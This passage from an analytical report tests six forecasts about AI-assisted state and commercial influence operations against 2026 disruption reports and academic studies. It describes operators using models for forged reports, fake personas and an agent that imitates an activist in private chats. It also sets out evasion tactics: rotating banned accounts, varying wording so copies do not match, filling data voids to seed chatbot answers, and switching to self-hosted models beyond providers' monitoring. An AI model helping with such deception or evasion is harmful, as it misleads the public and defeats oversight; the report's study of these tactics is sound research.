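| Data Center Bandwagon (China) | Comments, images, code, work reports | Choosing a live dispute, running accounts | Personas on social media | Two |
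| Tech and Tariffs (China) | Bulk comments, cartoons, work reports | Running accounts | Fake accounts on X | One |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts, logos, summaries | Building the site, copying articles | Social media, Telegram channels | Low Three |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Staff reports, forged leaks, scripts | Original research, the school hoax | News outlets, a politician | Five |
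| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Polishing articles, pitches, comments | Inventing authors, placing articles | About a dozen real outlets | Four |
| Radio Lengo Songo (Russia) | Scripts, contracts, staff scoring | Setting the line, running the station | FM radio, Telegram, local news | Four |
| State-media desks (Russia) | Translating, rewriting, captions | Editing and broadcasting | Established state outlets | None given |
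| Three propaganda bodies (Iran) | Plans, manuals, adapted bulletins | Repackaging and posting | Iranian platforms, social media | Three |
| LKM Company (France, commercial) | Writing and rewriting articles | Setting the slant, building sites | About 70 sites, fake accounts | Two |
| Malaysian election platform (Türkiye, commercial) | Software, voter targeting, dossiers | Selling and directing the service | About 1,000 fake accounts, one site | Two |
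| Muslim Brotherhood campaign (UAE) | Testimony, reports, profiles | Setting doctrine, paying for accounts | About 300 accounts, a front group | Three |
| People's Mojahedin (Iranian exiles) | Live impersonation, profiles | Approving content, running media | Private chats, the movement's media | Two |
| Awami League network (Bangladesh) | False stories, image descriptions | Writing the software, choosing themes | Video channels | Three |
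| Kenyan campaign (domestic) | Batches of 50 posts | Supplying themes and hashtags | X accounts, local influencers | One |

Anthropic and OpenAI apply the scale differently in the middle categories. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi network a Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence of a wider audience. It also gave the Emirati operation a Three for running across several platforms. OpenAI gave only a Two to "High Five", which flooded Facebook and TikTok with comments that hardly anyone answered. A Three from Anthropic may therefore correspond to a Two from OpenAI.

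The low ratings are based on more direct measurements. When STORM-2035 used ChatGPT again, its typical post on X had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, so OpenAI (2025) rated the operation Category One.

### What the operators used the models for

In most of the cases, operators used AI to translate and rewrite material, often to fit a particular country. Many also asked for text that would look human or hide the writer's native language.

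Staff reports were almost as common. All five operations that OpenAI described between June and October used ChatGPT to write or edit reports, or to summarise their own channels. Earlier operators also reported to their superiors, but those who use a commercial model to write their reports reveal them to the company that runs it. Dark Clark's reports contained names, pay and supposed successes that investigators could compare with published material, and Linvill told NPR that writing the reports this way had helped to get the operators caught.

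Forgers using AI models still had to know the real paperwork. The user in Bangui started from original design files, much as the KGB's forgers needed a genuine letterhead. Models also made it easier to invent people with portraits, biographies and reporters' bylines. The invented reporters on the 70 sites had few readers, but seven invented authors who submitted articles to real editors did better.

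Operators also used the models for management, which was less predictable. They asked for contracts, rules for dismissing staff, lists of targets and software to run accounts. Some also stored instructions that an AI agent could reuse to keep producing material without someone directing each session. People still made the important decisions. In the People's Mojahedin operation, for example, a committee approved the content.

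Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The comparison is fair for the front centre and the planted articles. It fits less well for an agent that talks to an activist's friends in the activist's own style, a job the Internet Research Agency would have had to give to an employee.

### Operators who came back

Banning an account rarely ends an operation. "Stop News", a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company, returned a year after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024 and targeted Africa and Britain. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), its operators had also turned to other companies' tools to make YouTube videos. In another case, OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted.

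The companies now share technical traces with each other and with platforms, and build automated checks for the habits of banned operators. Musser had estimated that each detection would cost an operator at most two hours' wages, and the man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

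## How the forecasts compare with the evidence

Each of the six forecasts included a result that would count against it. Most of the evidence comes from the 14 operations that OpenAI and Anthropic described between June and October 2026. The companies chose which operations to describe, so studies by outsiders are a useful check.

### Forecast 1: existing units adopt models first

This forecast is wrong if most state-linked operations caught using models came from groups with no earlier record. Nine of the 14 operations worked for a state or plausibly did. Wagner had created the radio station in Bangui years earlier, and the people rewriting news for Russian state media supplied established newsrooms. The Iranian propaganda bodies were established institutions, and Dark Clark's operators may have belonged to the network that Prigozhin built. For the other five, nobody has published enough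 to show how long the staff had done such work. If all five were newcomers, they would outnumber the established groups five to four, and the forecast would be wrong.

That seems unlikely. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI noted that the two Chinese campaigns had much in common with earlier Chinese government propaganda. Three of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, predated ChatGPT: Doppelganger, Spamouflage and an Iranian network called the International Union of Virtual Media. Outside the companies' reports, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) describes a Russian campaign active since 2023 that probably employs former staff of Prigozhin's troll farm.

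The evidence so far supports the forecast, but Goldstein's group was also right to expect newcomers. The French advertising agency, the Istanbul software company and the man in Bangladesh who used a script to request headlines all did work that would once have needed a large staff.

### Forecast 2: models save labour within old methods

OpenAI's remark that its October cases resembled complex pre-AI operations fits this forecast well. Much of the labour saved was clerical. For example, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) lists the data-centre campaign's requests to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets.

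Evidence from outside the companies is similar. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. The interviewees in Taiwan were people who counter propaganda, such as fact-checkers and officials, and those in India also included people who make it, such as political consultants and influencers. Most had expected many deepfakes, but deceptive fakes of candidates were fairly rare. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risk. The interviewees found AI most useful for working across languages and media and for evading detection, for example by varying the wording of a message so that copies did not match.

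The fieldwork ended in June 2024, and today's models are much better. The Indian creators were also working openly in their own country, where someone could sue them, so their caution is weak evidence of how a foreign intelligence service would behave.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. The site published more afterwards and covered a wider range of topics. Some articles still contained the operators' instructions to the model, including one to keep "a cynical tone" about the US government and NATO. The researchers also surveyed 880 American adults and found that the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI supercharges Russian propaganda machine without losing its punch*.

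Comparing one site with its own past cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time, such as in budget or staff. The survey is also limited because it measured how people reacted to articles the researchers showed them.

Analysts disagree about whether operators have used AI to publish more. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for Graphika, reported that the campaigns it examined had mainly gained speed and scale, although experts had expected them to become more sophisticated. The contractor Two Six Technologies trained software to find covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in data from 2024 to 2026, and found little sign that they were flooding the site with posts. The accounts had begun to behave more like people, and their operators used AI for pictures and translations. Both findings could be right, because a network can produce more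 in total while each account posts at a human pace. A troll farm in 2016 could have used all the methods described in the two studies if it had enough staff.

The strongest counterexample outside the companies' reports is GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company whose internal documents leaked in 2025. According to Lawfare, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. A system that did this for whole populations would go well beyond a troll farm. But the documents also cover work against the 2020 protests in Hong Kong, before ChatGPT, so the company seems to have added generative AI to an older business. Like Doppelganger's contractor, GoLaxy had reason to make its product sound impressive, and the documents alone cannot show how well the system works.

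The forecast holds for most of the known cases. The clearest exception is the People's Mojahedin agent that imitated an activist's style in chats with his contacts. An employee could have done this with a few people, but not cheaply with dozens.

### Forecast 3: distribution remains the bottleneck

The companies' ratings contradict one of this forecast's two parts, that most operations would stay in the two lowest categories of the Breakout Scale. Only six of the 13 rated operations did. However, OpenAI would probably have given a Two to the Bangladeshi and Emirati operations, which Anthropic rated a Three.

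| Category | Operations, as the companies rated them | With the two doubtful Threes counted as Twos |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 4 | 6 |
| Three | 4 | 2 |
| Four | 2 | 2 |
| Five | 1 | 1 |
| Share in the two lowest | 46 per cent | 62 per cent |

The count also depends on which operations the companies published. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones, so a fuller list would probably contain more failures. The ratings therefore cannot confirm or rule out this part of the forecast.

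The other part of the forecast was that operations reaching further would do so through an established outlet, a well-known person or paid advertising. Almost every case fits. Anthropic found that operations reached their widest real audiences through state media, mainly radio and television. The fictitious Iranian journalists reached readers through real editors. The Burke Institute is the one doubtful case, because its Telegram channels had thousands of followers and OpenAI does not explain how the channels gained them.

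Dark Clark, the only operation rated Category Five, is the hardest test. A Spanish-speaking officer could have written its hoax message to schools in Lima in any decade, and everything that followed, up to the Polish politician's reaction, depended on other people. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use ChatGPT to create campaign material. They may have used another company's model, but no public evidence suggests that AI got the story to the politician.

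AI probably helped Bogus Bylines more, because its operators needed English that an editor would accept. Better writing therefore also improved distribution. Many of the outlets were small, though, and the operators still had to find them and write to each one.

The best measurement of how far a recent operation spread comes from Clemson University researchers, who followed 11 stories that Storm-1516 had invented about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The stories claimed that he or his wife had bought luxuries such as a Bugatti or a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had used the word "Cartier" in posts about Zelensky before, so the researchers could measure each story's spread by the share of X posts mentioning him that also contained its keyword. Two of the researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, told Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers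 Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that a story made up, on average, about 8 per cent of all posts about him in the week after it appeared.

A keyword count includes posts that mock or deny the story. The researchers also picked well-documented stories, so the average may leave out some that did not spread. Even so, 8 per cent is a large share for an invented purchase, and Storm-1516 reached it by having influencers pass the story to communities that wanted to believe it. The site that Wack and colleagues studied helped spread a similar story, about yachts, which members of Congress shared. AI made that site's articles cheaper to produce, while influencers and politicians brought the story to its audience.

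Daepp and colleagues argue that law, reputation and social context did more to limit political deepfakes than quality, cost or distribution. This is convincing for domestic campaigners, but a foreign service has less to fear from the courts, and Daepp and colleagues accept that such restraints do little against AI's gains in efficiency. Their "social context" is whether people in a place find the material believable and worth sharing. That is close to what this report means by distribution, which is getting material to people who will take it seriously.

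If this forecast fails, chatbots are the most likely cause. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated claims from the video. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, described the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* and argues that a chatbot can give a falsehood more credibility than any social media post could.

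The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested topics that mainstream news hardly covers. Claude repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71 per cent. The researchers chose topics where they expected a problem, so these figures do not describe ordinary questions. They also do not show how many people ask about these topics. But an operator who fills a gap in news coverage can reach a chatbot's users without persuading an editor, and such gaps are easy to fill when text costs little to produce.

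### Forecast 4: infrastructure, leaks and carelessness expose operations

Testing this forecast requires knowing the first clue in each case, but the companies give one for only about five of the 14: Bangui, Kenya, the Russian state-media desks, the French agency and the Burke Institute. Those clues ranged from an outside tip to near-identical articles, and none was a language mistake. The "Svetofor coalition" was one, but it came up after the investigation had started.

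The leaked prompts in the articles that Wack and colleagues studied belong with carelessness, because nobody had checked the text before publishing it.

Many operators exposed themselves by telling a model what they were doing. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports that revealed a much wider set of operations, including work that other people had done with other tools. OpenAI concluded that these operations were "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

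The evidence supports the forecast, but an AI company finds operations mainly by looking at its own users. Readers therefore cannot tell from its cases how often a payment record, a defector or bad grammar would have exposed an operation first.

### Forecast 5: reports to sponsors exaggerate results

The forecast was that evidence would arrive slowly, through leaks, because sponsors keep these reports secret. It came sooner because Dark Clark's operators had ChatGPT write their reports, and OpenAI could check the claims against public events. The Istanbul company's dashboards also showed far more success than Anthropic could find.

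These two cases support the forecast, but they are not enough to show how common exaggeration is. Results are easy to exaggerate when an operation joins an argument that already has momentum. Researchers told CyberScoop that this can make the operation look more effective than it is. Nimmo, OpenAI's investigator, said the Chinese posts about data centres had joined an existing debate and that he saw no sign they had succeeded. An officer could still have sent headquarters a month of angry headlines about electricity bills as evidence of success.

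The choice of measure adds to the problem. Hybrid CoE's *The impact of Kremlin disinformation* (2024) considers how often others repeat a narrative as one indicator of success, alongside the methods the KGB used to judge its own work. Officers can count repetition, but people may repeat a story to mock it.

### Forecast 6: the most effective uses come late

This forecast, which has another year to run, would be wrong if an operation that depended on something only a model can do reached Category Five or Six by the end of 2027. Dark Clark did not depend on a model in that way. JD Vance, now vice-president, repeated one of Storm-1516's stories, according to Meduza, but influencers could have spread that story without AI.

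The forecast is most likely to prove wrong because of persuasion through conversation, at which models do well in experiments. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, led by Kobi Hackenburg, reported in June 2026 that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In earlier experiments discussed by Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) in *The Persuasion Machine*, chatbots shifted voters' preferences between candidates and weakened belief in conspiracy theories.

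In these experiments the researchers have already solved the problem that Secondary Infektion never solved. They recruit the participants, who agree to take part and usually stay to the end. An operator has to find the right people, get an account past the platform's checks and persuade a stranger to keep writing back. Suppose a service messages 100,000 people, 2 per cent of them hold a real conversation, and one in five of those conversations changes a mind:

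100,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 400 people

Both rates are assumptions. If everyone contacted had talked, as in a laboratory, the result would be 20,000.

A covert persona may also persuade fewer of the people it talks to. If it argues about a single policy all day, it will soon stop looking like an ordinary person, so it can raise the subject only occasionally. If as a result it changed one mind in a hundred, the 2,000 conversations in the example would change about 20 minds. A persona that someone takes for a friend might do better, and Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents to join communities and influence them gradually.

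The calculation also shows why some people remain alarmed. Messages from a model cost very little, and a service that could send ten million would change 40,000 minds at the higher rate. It would then be limited by the supply of accounts and the platform's ability to remove them, though better software may ease both limits. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told reporters in August 2025 that he was seeing propagandists develop and deliver material with unprecedented efficiency, speed and scale, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). The evidence supports him on production but is weaker on delivery, although that will change if chatbots become a regular channel for planted stories.

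DiResta (2026) is more cautious, arguing in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns change public opinion remains an open question. This view fits the evidence better, because the laboratory results are strong but no one has yet shown the same effect in a covert operation.

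### What the disruption reports leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic can see only the models they run, so an operator who runs a model on private machines does not appear in their reports. GoLaxy may be one such operator. According to an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the company's platform works with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

Some operators have good reason to switch models. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write content promoting claims from Russian, Iranian and Chinese state-linked sources. It used four kinds of request, from a plain order for a social media post to an instruction to act as a news influencer, and another model judged whether each answer kept the claim or made it worse. Ministral 14B, a small model that users can run themselves, kept the claim or made it worse in about 91 per cent of answers,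 compared with 9 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A user whom Claude refuses can therefore quickly get the same post from another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI can monitor, still kept the claim in 44.5 per cent of answers, so refusals alone would not stop most operators from using it either.

None of the requests mentioned disinformation or where the claim came from, and a press officer might make the same requests. Some of the models that resisted best did so partly by refusing to write about politics at all, which would also inconvenience ordinary campaigners.

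Even operators who use ChatGPT may do most of their work elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that they may use different models at different stages. It saw no campaign material from most of Dark Clark's activity, possibly because people or another company's model wrote it. The evidence on forecast 2 is therefore weaker than it looks, because the most automated part of an operation may run where no one is monitoring it. The evidence on forecast 3 has the same weakness. A swarm of personas that won a community's trust and stayed hidden would not appear in any of the 14 cases, and the operations that investigators miss may well be the better ones.

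The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI has a stake in building data centres. Anthropic was planning a stock market listing when it published its September report, as the Florida radio station WDBO noted. Two days before the report, one of Anthropic's researchers had announced a resignation over concerns about how AI companies, including Anthropic, were developing the technology. These interests do not all favour exaggeration. Alarming cases show that a company is vigilant, but also that customers misuse its product, and a low rating suggests that the misuse did little harm.

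Fewer people can now check what the companies publish. Axios reported in 2025 that the US government was cutting back on exposing influence campaigns, and Jackson said in the Clemson interview that the government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor them. During the Cold War, the Active Measures Working Group could compare a suspicious document with files from the CIA, the FBI and the embassies. An outsider today can check that a post exists but cannot check the prompts that produced it.

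None of the 14 cases involves the American government, though it has run covert accounts before. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reported that the US military was interested in buying machine-learning technology for propaganda campaigns abroad, but the document does not show that it went on to use the technology in one. Quelle and colleagues took their claims only from Russia, Iran and China, which they chose because these states are authoritarian and their operations are well documented. The public evidence is therefore a poor guide to how much Western governments have used these models. Those governments' contractors could run an open model on their own machines, where OpenAI and Anthropic would not see how it was used.
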